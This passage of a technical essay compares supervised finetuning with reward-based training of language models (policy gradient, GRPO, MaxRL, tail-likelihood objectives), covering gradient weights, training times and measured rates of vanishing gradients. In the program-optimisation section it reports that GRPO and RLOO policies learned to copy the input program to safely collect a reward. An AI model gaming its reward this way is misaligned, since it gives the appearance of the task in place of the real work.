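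The minimum average loss is usually above zero. If experts answer a prompt with B half the time and C half the time, the lowest possible average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which a model reaches by giving B and C a probability of one half each. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, also states that at the supervised optimum, the model's actions are as varied as those in the demonstrations. In 54 held-out situations, its supervised agent chose more varied actions than the base model, while an agent trained by policy gradient chose less varied ones.

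Individual demonstrations still produce gradients at the optimum. In the B-and-C case, a demonstration of C has slopes of +0.5 on C and −0.5 on B, which gives a gradient of length 0.71. A demonstration of B has the opposite slopes. The two gradients cancel on average, but a batch with more Cs than Bs still moves the model, and the next batch may move it back. So one example can have a large SFT gradient even when the model has nothing left to learn from the dataset.

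A small average gradient also doesn't prove that the model is good. Suppose A and B are each worth 0.8 and C is worth 1, and the demonstrations are 60% A and 40% B. The model from the example already matches them almost perfectly. Its average SFT gradient has slopes of 0 on A, +0.001 on B and −0.001 on C, so it is tiny and points slightly away from C, the best reply. The SFT gradient survives when the model is worse than its demonstrations. If the demonstrations are mediocre, the gradient shrinks as the model becomes equally mediocre, and training may make the model worse along the way.

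The average SFT gradient is zero when the model matches the demonstrations, but it can also be zero when the model doesn't. Prompts share the same parameters, so the gradients from two prompts can cancel, and a network too small to fit both will stop improving before it matches the demonstrations for both. This is why Razin and colleagues make only the weaker claim that the SFT gradient need not vanish unless the loss is nearly minimal.

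### How long each method takes

Both gradients change as the model learns, so one that starts out 1,000 times larger won't make training 1,000 times faster. Razin and colleagues work out the training times for a simple classifier that multiplies an input vector by a matrix of parameters to get one logit per label, then applies softmax. The training inputs are orthonormal (they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other), so learning one doesn't affect the others. Training uses exact gradients and follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps.

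The theorem concerns a training input that the initial model gets wrong, with all the wrong labels equally likely. It compares the times at which the correct label first becomes the most likely one (or ties for first place):

$$t_{\text{reward}} \ge \frac{c_1}{\text{STD}^2} + c_2, \qquad t_{\text{SFT}} \le c_3 \ln\frac{1}{\text{STD}} + c_4$$

$\text{STD}$ is the reward standard deviation at the start, and the constants don't depend on the initial parameters. Dividing the standard deviation by 10 multiplies the main term of the reward time by 100, but only adds a constant to the limit on the SFT time.

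With two labels, a single training input and rewards of 0 and 1, we can calculate both times exactly. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct label, and let

$$m = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

be the gap by which the wrong label's logit exceeds the correct one's. The correct label catches up when $m = 0$.

Under reward training, the correct logit rises at a rate of $p(1-p)$ and the wrong one falls at the same rate. The gap therefore closes at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. Substituting $p = 1/(1+e^m)$ turns this into

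$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\frac{1}{1+\cosh m}, \qquad t_{\text{reward}} = \int_0^m (1+\cosh u)\, du = m + \sinh m$$

Under SFT, the correct logit rises at a rate of $1-p$ and the wrong one falls at the same rate, so

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -\frac{2}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad t_{\text{SFT}} = \int_0^m \frac{1+e^{-u}}{2}\, du = \frac{m+1-e^{-m}}{2}$$

In these formulas $m$ is the starting gap, and time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

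| Starting probability $p$ | Reward standard deviation | Reward training time | SFT time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 54 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 506 | 4.0 | 128 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 500,000 | 7.4 | 67,500 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the third row means about 5,060 steps of reward training or 40 of SFT. For small $p$, the reward time is close to $1/(2\,\text{STD}^2)$ and the SFT time is close to $\ln(1/\text{STD}) + 1/2$, so here the theorem's bounds have the right form. (Razin and colleagues use rewards of 1 and −1, which doubles the reward gradient and halves the reward time.)

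Reward training spends most of its time at the beginning. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 250 units of time, half of what it needs to reach 50%. It reaches 1% after about 452 units, then 50% after only 54 more. SFT closes the gap at an almost constant rate while the correct label is rare, because $1-p$ is close to 1. SFT's advantage shrinks as $p$ grows. Its gradient is only twice the reward gradient at $p = 0.5$, and 11% larger at $p = 0.9$.

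### When some wrong answers are better than others

The theorem assumes that all wrong labels are equally likely and equally bad, which favours reward training. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers a model with $K \ge 3$ possible answers, one of them the best and another a clear second best. If the best answer starts at a small probability $x$, exact policy gradient steps take time at least of order $x^{-(K-1)}$ to get close to the optimum. With three answers, making the best one ten times less likely at the start multiplies this lower bound by 100. When all wrong answers are equal, the time grows only about tenfold.

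The extra delay comes from the second-best answer. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain it using the rule that each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. Bad answers lower the average reward, so a common, fairly good answer has a positive advantage, and its logit rises much faster than that of the rare best answer. In the three-reply example with B worth 0.5, B's slope was +0.120 and C's only +0.0008. At first C still gains a little probability because A's logit is falling. Soon after B overtakes A, however, C starts to lose probability even though its logit is still rising. In one of Mei and Osband's examples, the answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Policy gradient moves toward the second-best answer and takes over 7,000 iterations to move away from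 it.

SFT on the best answer avoids this trap because its gradient doesn't depend on the other answers' rewards. If each answer has its own logit, the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$ of the demonstrated answer rise at a rate between $1-p$ and $2(1-p)$, however many wrong answers there are and however the model divides its probability among them. The rate is always $2(1-p)$ when there are only two answers, so reaching 50% with more answers takes at most twice as long. From a start of 0.001, that upper limit is 7.9 units of time.

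Wang and colleagues also analyse an intermediate method, which helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the demonstration. It samples answers from the model, weights them by reward, and takes many gradient steps towards the weighted answers as a fixed target before sampling again. With a suitable number of steps per round, it needs time of order $x^{-1}\ln(1/x)$, far less than the exact policy gradient. This is still much slower than SFT on an outside demonstration, which needs about $\ln(1/x)$. The target comes from the model's own answers, so the best answer is rare in it too.

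### Long answers and sampling noise

The theorem treats an answer as a single label, but a language model has to get a whole sequence right. Suppose the only correct answer has ten tokens, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.1 given the correct earlier tokens. The whole answer then has a probability of $10^{-10}$, so the reward gradient is $10^{-10}$ times the SFT gradient. SFT still has a slope of 0.9 on the logit of each demonstrated token. It conditions each prediction on the demonstration's earlier tokens, so the tenth token gets a full correction even though the model would almost never generate the first nine correctly by itself.

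Sampling puts reward training at a further disadvantage. The theorem assumes reward training has its exact gradient, which nobody can compute for real language models. At a pass rate of one in a million, a training run would have to score a million answers on average to find a correct one, and until then every 0/1 reward is 0 and provides no learning signal. SFT also has sampling noise, but only from the choice of demonstrations, because the network can compute the exact gradient for a given demonstration in one pass.

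Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) include both long answers and sampling in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. They train only the final linear layer of a model that produces sequences of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, and each prompt has a single correct answer. They assume that some setting of that layer scores each correct next token above the alternatives by a margin $\gamma$. Supervised training then needs about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, almost regardless of the answers' length. On prompts where the base model gives the correct answer a probability of at least $\alpha$, their policy gradient method needs about $(1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ scored answers.

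If the base model is no better than random guessing on a prompt, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$, and the number of scored answers needed grows exponentially with answer length. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no other algorithm with the same base model and kind of reward can do substantially better. A reward that checks every token replaces the factor $k^N$ with $Nk$, which suggests that the difficulty comes from rewarding only fully correct answers.

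### Deep networks

In a deep network, the SFT gradient on the parameters is the logit gradient multiplied by the network's Jacobian and summed over positions. Parts of it can cancel, so the lower bound of $1-p$ no longer applies. Training on one prompt also changes the model's outputs on others. Reward training on easy prompts might lower the pass rate on a hard one, or it might raise it, in which case the theorem would overstate the delay.

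The theorem assumes gradient flow, so it also doesn't cover Adam, but the gap between the two methods appears in experiments that use it. Razin and colleagues trained three small networks with Adam on classification tasks with few enough labels to compute exact gradients. For some inputs, they chose a correct label that the initial model hardly ever produced. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on these inputs, while reward training failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time. So the gap isn't limited to linear models, although classifiers with ten labels or fewer are very different from language models writing whole paragraphs.

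### The price of the label

The comparison also gives the two methods different information. SFT is given the correct answer, whereas reward training only gets scores for the model's own answers. Suppose we had a verifier but no demonstration. We could sample until an answer passed and then run SFT on it, but this would take 1,000 samples on average at a pass rate of 0.1%, and a million at a pass rate of one in a million. SFT saves time largely because it skips this search, but whoever wrote the demonstration already had to find the answer some other way.

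The analysis by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu supports this reading. One version of their policy gradient algorithm keeps sampling answers to a prompt until one is correct. With no limit on attempts, its updates are the same as those of supervised training, and the scored answers are used only to recover the label. If nobody can write a correct answer, SFT cannot achieve its time of 4.0 units, however large the gradient would have been.

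## Do the two objectives differ only in how they weight hard inputs?

When a prompt has a single correct answer, the supervised gradient is the reward gradient multiplied by $1/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. On one prompt, this factor only changes the step size, but in a training set, where all prompts share parameters, it also determines how much each prompt counts. With one correct answer per prompt and exact gradients, SFT is therefore just reward training with extra weight on hard prompts. This description fails when the model samples no correct answer or when several different answers are correct.

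### One formula for many objectives

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and training maximises the average over prompts of $h(p(x))$, where $h$ is some increasing function. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_x\left[w(p(x))\, \nabla p(x)\right], \qquad w(p) = h'(p)$$

Expected reward is the case $h(p) = p$, so its weight is 1 everywhere. The log-likelihood of success, $h(p) = \log p$, has weight $1/p$. GRPO divides by the reward standard deviation, so its weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

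*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes MaxRL, whose weight depends on a whole number $T$ that grows with the number of samples per prompt. The table uses $T = 16$.

| Objective | Weight $w(p)$ | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, with exact mean and standard deviation | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 31.6 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, $T = 16$ | $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$ | 15.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
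| Log-likelihood of success | $1/p$ | 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.01 |

Only the ratios within a row matter much, because adjusting the learning rate can compensate for a common factor. The log-likelihood gives the hardest of these prompts 500 times the weight of the middle one. Unusually, GRPO's weight also rises for prompts the model already answers correctly almost every time.

The gradient $\nabla p$ already contains a factor of $p(1-p)$. Multiplying these weights by that factor gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $1-p$ for the log-likelihood. At a pass rate of 0.001, these are about 0.03 and 0.999, so only the log-likelihood keeps a gradient of ordinary size.

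### How the scoring of samples sets the objective

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive such weights for algorithms that work from a finite number of samples. Take an algorithm that samples $M$ answers to a prompt and multiplies each answer's gradient by a number depending on whether it is correct and how many of the others are. If $s$ of the other answers are correct, let this number be $b_s$ for a correct answer and $a_s$ for a wrong one. A constant multiplier contributes nothing on average, so the expected update is $(b_s - a_s)\nabla p$. Averaging over $s$, which has a binomial distribution, gives

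$$w(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{M-1} (b_s - a_s) \binom{M-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{M-1-s}$$

In this formula, the choice of advantage determines which function of the pass rate the algorithm maximizes. It can also reduce noise, which is the purpose textbooks usually give for it.

With 16 samples, the formula gives GRPO weights of about 3.9, 1.9 and 3.7 at the table's three pass rates, instead of 31.6, 2.0 and 10.1. A real GRPO run with 16 samples therefore favours the hardest prompt over the middle one by about 2 to 1 rather than 16 to 1. The hardest prompt's weight is limited because, at a pass rate of 0.001, a group that contains any correct answer almost always contains exactly one, and that answer's advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$ however rare success is.

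Davis and Recht's version of rejection sampling averages $\nabla \log p(y|x)$ over the correct answers in the group and skips the prompt if there are none. This is gradient ascent on a function that approaches $\log p$, up to a constant, as the group size $M$ grows. To optimize $\log p$ exactly, the algorithm has to sample until it has a fixed number of correct answers. If GRPO divided by the variance instead of the standard deviation, it would optimize something close to the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

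The $1/p$ factor depends on averaging within each prompt. Rejection-sampling finetuning often pools all the correct answers into one dataset, where a prompt with 100 successes counts 100 times as much as a prompt with one. This removes the $1/p$, so the first training step roughly follows the gradient of expected reward instead.

### Expected reward as the first term of a series

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, $1-(1-p)^k$. The standard series for the logarithm is

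$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{k-1}\, \nabla p$$

The $k=1$ term is $\nabla p$, the gradient of the expected reward. MaxRL keeps the first $T$ terms, and summing them as a geometric series gives the weight in the table.

For easy prompts, the later terms hardly matter because they shrink quickly. At $p = 0.99$, the second term is a hundredth of the first. At $p = 0.001$, the early terms are nearly equal, so $T$ terms give a weight of about $T$ when $T$ is well below 1,000. Reaching 90% of the full weight of 1,000 takes about 2,300 terms.

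The truncated sum can be estimated by changing only the divisor in the basic policy gradient, which adds up $\nabla \log p(y|x)$ over the correct answers and divides by the number of samples, $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of correct answers, $K$, and makes no update if $K = 0$. When at least one answer is correct, the average over the correct answers has expectation $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. The probability of at least one correct answer is $1-(1-p)^N$, so the expected update is $\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p} \nabla p$, which has exactly the MaxRL weight with $T = N$.

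The practical version also subtracts a baseline, so the advantage becomes $(r_i - \bar r)/\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. With one correct answer out of 16, the correct answer gets an advantage of 15 and each wrong one gets −1, compared with 3.87 and −0.26 under GRPO. Skipping the baseline in groups with no correct answer removes one term from the series, so $T$ becomes $N-1$.

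Taking more samples therefore reduces noise around a fixed objective when maximizing expected reward, but in MaxRL it also moves the objective closer to $\log p$. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) adds a temperature that, when lowered, smoothly changes the weighting from that of the basic policy gradient to that of MaxRL with $T = M-1$.

### What the weighting does in training

Image classification allows a clean test because each image has one correct label and $\log p$ can be computed exactly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports runs with ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The network started from random parameters, so its initial pass rate was about 0.1%. A sampled label earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

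Ordinary cross-entropy training improved steadily. The basic policy gradient barely improved, even with many samples per image, and pass rates were still below 0.3% after 1,500 steps. MaxRL came close to cross-entropy with at least 1,024 samples per image, while GRPO improved with more samples but remained worse. Consistent with the factors above, gradients on individual images were largest near a pass rate of zero for cross-entropy and MaxRL, and near 0.5 for GRPO. But starting from random parameters is an extreme case, because a pretrained language model can already solve many of its training prompts.

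Two further experiments used small models that could already solve some tasks. One trained a 3-million-parameter network, after brief SFT, on a million different mazes. The other trained SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter language model, for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both sampled 128 answers per prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes PKPO, which optimises pass@16 directly.

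| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K, MaxRL and GRPO differ modestly in accuracy with one attempt but greatly with many. GRPO drove most prompts to a pass rate of 0 or 1, where they no longer give a reward gradient. MaxRL learned more slowly at first but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes over the data. MaxRL also beat PKPO by 60.3% to 53.6% at pass@16, which PKPO optimises. So the weighting affects the final result of training, and optimising the evaluation metric directly doesn't guarantee the best score on it.

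The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on POLARIS-53K, a set of about 50,000 mathematics problems, for 1,000 steps with 16 answers per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. It improved pass@k over both GRPO and the original model in seven of the eight model-benchmark pairs. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same success rate. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 27 at least once in 4,096 attempts after MaxRL and 23 after GRPO. The original model also solved 23.

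*ANCORA* (2026), which trains models on problems they generate themselves, provides some contrary evidence. It uses MaxRL's division by the mean, but its early exploratory runs showed no large or consistent advantage over dividing by the standard deviation, although these weren't a controlled comparison.

### Is any weighting best?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ to $h(p) = p$. For a single question, maximizing any increasing $h(p)$ also maximizes $p$. The same holds for a whole dataset if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, because each $h$ is largest when all the probability is on correct answers. They compare the debate over GRPO and the basic policy gradient to the debate over log loss and hinge loss in classification, where the best choice varies by task.

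The MaxRL results are compatible with this. Davis and Recht's argument is about the optimum, and they allow that $h$ may affect the path to it. Training runs stop long before the optimum, and the model may never start improving on a prompt whose weight is too small. How much this matters depends on how many such prompts there are.

Weighting hard prompts heavily can also lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why this sometimes happens when optimising pass@k. On any one prompt, the two gradients point the same way, because the pass@k gradient is the pass@1 gradient multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that prompt. They can conflict when summed over prompts that interfere with each other.

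Consider an easy prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and a hard one with 0.01. Let the inner product of $\nabla p$ with itself be 1 for the easy prompt and 0.3 for the hard one, and let the inner product between the two be −0.5. With equal weights, a small step changes the sum of the pass rates by $1 + 0.3 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ times the learning rate. Pass@10 weights the prompts by 0.02 and 9.1, and the change becomes

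$$0.02\,(1 - 0.5) + 9.1\,(0.3 - 0.5) \approx -1.8$$

Average pass@10 rises and average pass@1 falls. The log-likelihood weights, 2 and 100, would lower pass@1 here too.

Giving hard inputs more weight can also make the update noisier. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies the weights $p^{-\gamma}$, which give expected reward at $\gamma = 0$ and the log-likelihood at $\gamma = 1$, and also allow $\gamma > 1$. The finite-sample version multiplies the average gradient of the correct answers by a scale that depends on how many there were. With one success in 16, the scale is 1/16 at $\gamma = 0$, 1 at $\gamma = 1$ and 8.5 at $\gamma = 2$. The variance of the update grows with the square of this scale, and an average over a single correct answer is already noisy. Zheng concludes from a theoretical analysis that the best $\gamma$ depends on the evaluation metric, on how readily each prompt's pass rate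 responds to training, and on the noise. Zheng uses $\gamma = 1$ as a reference point and does not claim that it is optimal in general.

Choosing the right prompts does not make the methods equivalent either. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling finetuning on a synthetic counting task, using the same prompts, verifier and Qwen3-4B base model. Rejection-sampling finetuning sampled answers once from the base model and trained on correct ones. In the mixed-difficulty set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training answers.

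GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on test problems, even though Chaudhry tuned only rejection sampling. Most of the gain came from hard problems, where the GRPO models solved 41% to 58% and the rejection-sampling models solved 23% to 30%. Restricting the pool to prompts that the base model sometimes solved did not help. Drawing new samples from the improved model over three rounds closed about 30% of the gap on those prompts. The pool still favoured easy prompts, so part of the remaining gap may come from weighting. But GRPO also refreshed its samples at every step and learned from wrong answers, and we can't tell from a single synthetic task how much each difference contributed.

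### Graded rewards

So far $p$ has been the probability of success, which isn't defined for a graded reward. The simplest extension of MaxRL maximises $\log V$, whose gradient is $\nabla V / V$. This helps when the average reward $V$ is small, but not when all the likely answers are equally mediocre. In the three-reply example with rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 1, dividing by $V = 0.8$ raises the slope on C's logit only from 0.0002 to 0.00025.

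Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by treating every reward threshold as its own success test. For rewards between 0 and 1, let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that a sampled answer scores above $\tau$. Then

$$V = \int_0^1 p(\tau)\, d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{tail}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Expected reward adds up these probabilities, while the tail objective adds up their logarithms, which gives more weight to thresholds that the model rarely clears. In the example just given, every reply clears the thresholds below 0.8, so these contribute no gradient. Only C clears the remaining fifth of the range, where the thresholds have weight $1/0.001$. This gives C a slope of 0.2, a thousand times its slope under expected reward.

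The tail objective also helps when a fairly good reply crowds out the best one. With rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the slopes on B and C were +0.120 and +0.0008 under expected reward, and are +0.100 and +0.500 under the tail objective. For 0/1 rewards, all thresholds define the same event, so the method reduces to MaxRL. The tail objective's gradient is again a harmonic sum, now of the gradients of the expected best reward among $k$ samples.

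In practice, the algorithm has to compute the gradient from a group of sampled answers. At each reward threshold, it divides one unit of credit equally among the answers whose reward exceeds that threshold, so the answer with the highest reward gets all the credit for thresholds that no other answer exceeds.

The difference is clear in a program optimisation test, where Qwen3-1.7B had to rewrite slow programs to run faster. The reward was the speedup, or 0 if the new program was wrong. Before training, 2.1% of the model's rewrites were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, which safely earns 1, much as the maze policies described earlier learned always to retreat. The tail objective reached an average reward of 2.92. Its best rewrite out of 1,024 was on average 7.7 times faster than the original, while GRPO and RLOO produced no speedup. However, the model trained on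 it wrote a lower share of correct programs, because it kept attempting risky rewrites.

The benefit depends on good answers being rare. On mazes with graded rewards, Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied the amount of SFT so that the starting model found a shortest path between 0.01% and about 1% of the time. At the low end, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably while the tail objective succeeded, but the methods performed much more similarly at the high end.

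### What no weighting can supply

MaxRL's weight of 15.9 at a pass rate of 0.001 is an average over very unequal groups. With 16 samples per group, 98.4% of groups contain no correct answer and produce no update. The other 1.6% produce, on average, the full log-likelihood gradient, which has a weight of 1,000. At a pass rate of one in a million, fewer than two groups in 100,000 contain a correct answer. The log-likelihood weight $1/p$ is then a million, but MaxRL's average weight with 16 samples is at most 16.

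Like MaxRL, GRPO, RLOO and the basic policy gradient make no update in groups without a correct answer. MaxRL could keep its baseline in such groups, which would make every sampled wrong answer less likely. On average this would add less than one unit of weight, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports better results without it. Making 16 wrong answers less likely also doesn't identify a correct one. Davis and Recht write that these algorithms can't make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers. The engineer can supply correct answers as demonstrations.

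When several answers are correct, a demonstration also adds something that no weight on $\nabla p$ can reproduce. Let $y^*$ be a correct demonstration and $p(x)$ the pass rate. Then

$$\log p(y^*|x) = \log p(x) + \log \frac{p(y^*|x)}{p(x)}$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of success. The second is the logarithm of the demonstration's share of the total probability of correct answers, and SFT raises that too. With a single correct answer, the share is always 1 and the second term is zero. If B and C are both correct in the three-reply example, C's share is 0.0025, and the second term adds a slope of +0.9975 on C and −0.9975 on B, which only moves probability from one correct answer to the other.

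In language model tasks, an input usually has many correct outputs. A mathematics problem may have one correct numerical answer but an enormous number of valid solutions leading to it, and a verifier that checks the answer accepts them all. SFT on one written solution also trains the model to prefer that solution's method, wording and length.

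## How often does the reward gradient vanish in real training?

In 2023, Razin and colleagues found that the reward gradient vanished for a large part of some datasets when they trained small models with PPO. Developers now mostly train by sampling a group of answers to each prompt and scoring them with a verifier. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the group contributes nothing to the reward gradient. In the recent GRPO runs described below, this usually happened to between 30% and 70% of groups.

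### The evidence from 2023

GRUE is a benchmark of seven text generation datasets for reinforcement learning on language models. Razin and colleagues trained GPT-2 on two of the datasets and T5-base on the other five, once with PPO and once with SFT. They also sampled ten outputs per input from the pretrained models and measured the mean and standard deviation of the rewards.

In three datasets, NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen, many inputs had a low average reward and a reward standard deviation near zero. On NarrativeQA (questions about a passage) and ToTTo (table descriptions), the pretrained model often just continued the input. By contrast, almost every input in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, had either varied rewards or a high average reward.

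The table gives the correlation, across inputs, between the initial reward standard deviation and the size of the change in average reward during training.

| Method | NarrativeQA | ToTTo | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training (PPO) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| SFT | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, PPO mostly changed the rewards on inputs where they already varied, while SFT changed the rewards on the other inputs about as much. The two methods look the same on IMDB because most inputs with little reward variation already had high rewards, which left little to improve. Across the seven datasets, PPO fell further behind SFT when more inputs had a low reward standard deviation.

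These correlations could have another cause. PPO samples only a few of the enormous number of outputs a language model can produce, so it may have missed the good ones. The classification experiments described earlier avoid this problem by using exact gradients. The three networks were a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), ResNet18 on CIFAR10 (photographs) and BERT-mini on STS-B (sentence similarity, rounded to six scores).

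Razin and colleagues first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per input, some of them chosen at random. Finetuning then gave a reward of 1 for a single label and −1 for all others. For some inputs, the label with reward 1 was one the network already gave. For the rest, it was a new label, so nearly all the network's probability was on labels with a reward of −1.

Reward training stalled only on the second kind of input, while SFT succeeded on both. Poor exploration can't explain the stall, because every update took every label into account. The result was the same when the difficult inputs started with an average reward of 0.5 instead of −1, so low rewards weren't the cause either. Poor exploration may still have made things worse on GRUE, but a vanishing gradient is enough to stall training on its own.

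### Remedies that failed

Razin and colleagues then tried three standard adjustments on NarrativeQA, where PPO with default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101.

| Adjustment | Values tried | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Higher temperature | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |

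A higher learning rate, a higher temperature and an entropy bonus all failed to beat the default, while running SFT first raised the reward to 0.537. A higher learning rate doesn't help because it leaves the inputs' relative contributions to the gradient unchanged. A higher temperature flattens the distribution by dividing the logits before the softmax, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for staying random. Both can produce a gradient where there was none, but randomly changing a bad sentence usually produces another bad one, so the new gradient seldom points towards a higher reward.

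GPT-2 and T5-base are tiny by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback, so we can infer little about current models from the rates on GRUE. However, verifiers make such rates much easier to calculate and log.

### The probability of an equal-reward group

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and the trainer samples $G$ answers. All of them are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the probability of an equal-reward group is

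$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate $p$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

The formula gives the same values for $p$ and $1-p$, so a prompt with a pass rate of 99% also produces equal-reward groups 92% of the time at $G=8$. When successes are rare, a group contains one with probability of about $Gp$. For half of groups to be mixed, each needs about $0.7/p$ samples, or 69 at a pass rate of 1%. With eight samples, most groups are equal-reward once the pass rate falls below 8.3%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) proves that such a threshold exists for every group size of three or more. In its experiments, 85% of groups were equal-reward at the worst point of training.

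Putting a dataset's average pass rate into the formula underestimates how often the gradient vanishes. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 1% and half have 99%, the average is 50%, for which the formula gives 0.8% at $G=8$. The true rate is 92%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error always goes in this direction, because the formula is a convex function of $p$.

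Real groups more likely agree so often because pass rates vary across prompts than because answers within a group are dependent. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* that treating the answers as independent is optimistic, since they tend to fail in similar ways. However, answers drawn separately from one model with one prompt are independent even if they all make the same mistake. A common mistake just means that $p$ is low.

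An equal-reward group is also not the same thing as a vanishing expected gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the GRPO update from a group with $k$ correct answers is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\right)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the averages of $\nabla \log p(y|x)$ over the group's correct and wrong answers. The factor in front is the group's own reward standard deviation. With eight answers it is 0.33 for one success and 0.5 for four, so it is never small unless it is zero. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.001, GRPO therefore doesn't make steady tiny improvements. It makes no update 99.2% of the time and one of fairly ordinary size in the remaining 0.8% of groups. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 has a healthy expected gradient, yet 43% of its groups are still wasted.

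### Measured rates

Koyluoglu (*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues (*EP-GRPO*, 2026), and Nie and colleagues logged equal-reward groups during training on mathematics. Bay and Yearick instead calculated the rate of such groups from 64 recorded answers by Llama-3.1-8B to each of 215,608 problems.

| Measurement | Data | Answers per group | Equal-reward groups |
|---|---|---|---|
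| Nie and colleagues | GSM8K | 4 | 69% |
| Yu and colleagues | MATH | 8 | 59% |
| Koyluoglu | DeepScaleR | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 62%, 48%, 37%, 31% |
| Bay and Yearick | Big-Math | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 59%, 44%, 32%, 23%, 17% |

These rates depend on the match between model and dataset, so GRPO has no single fixed rate. The rate can vary even more on agent tasks. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports an average rate of 42% on ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, with individual training iterations ranging from 10% to 90%.

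One GSM8K experiment shows how much the wording of the prompt can matter. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model with a prompt that described the answer format but gave no examples. The model got 0.08% of answers right. It often produced the requested tags but filled them with fragments of web code or a repetition of the question. At that pass rate, at least 99.4% of groups of eight answers are all wrong, so a run of 6,400 groups would yield about 40 useful ones.

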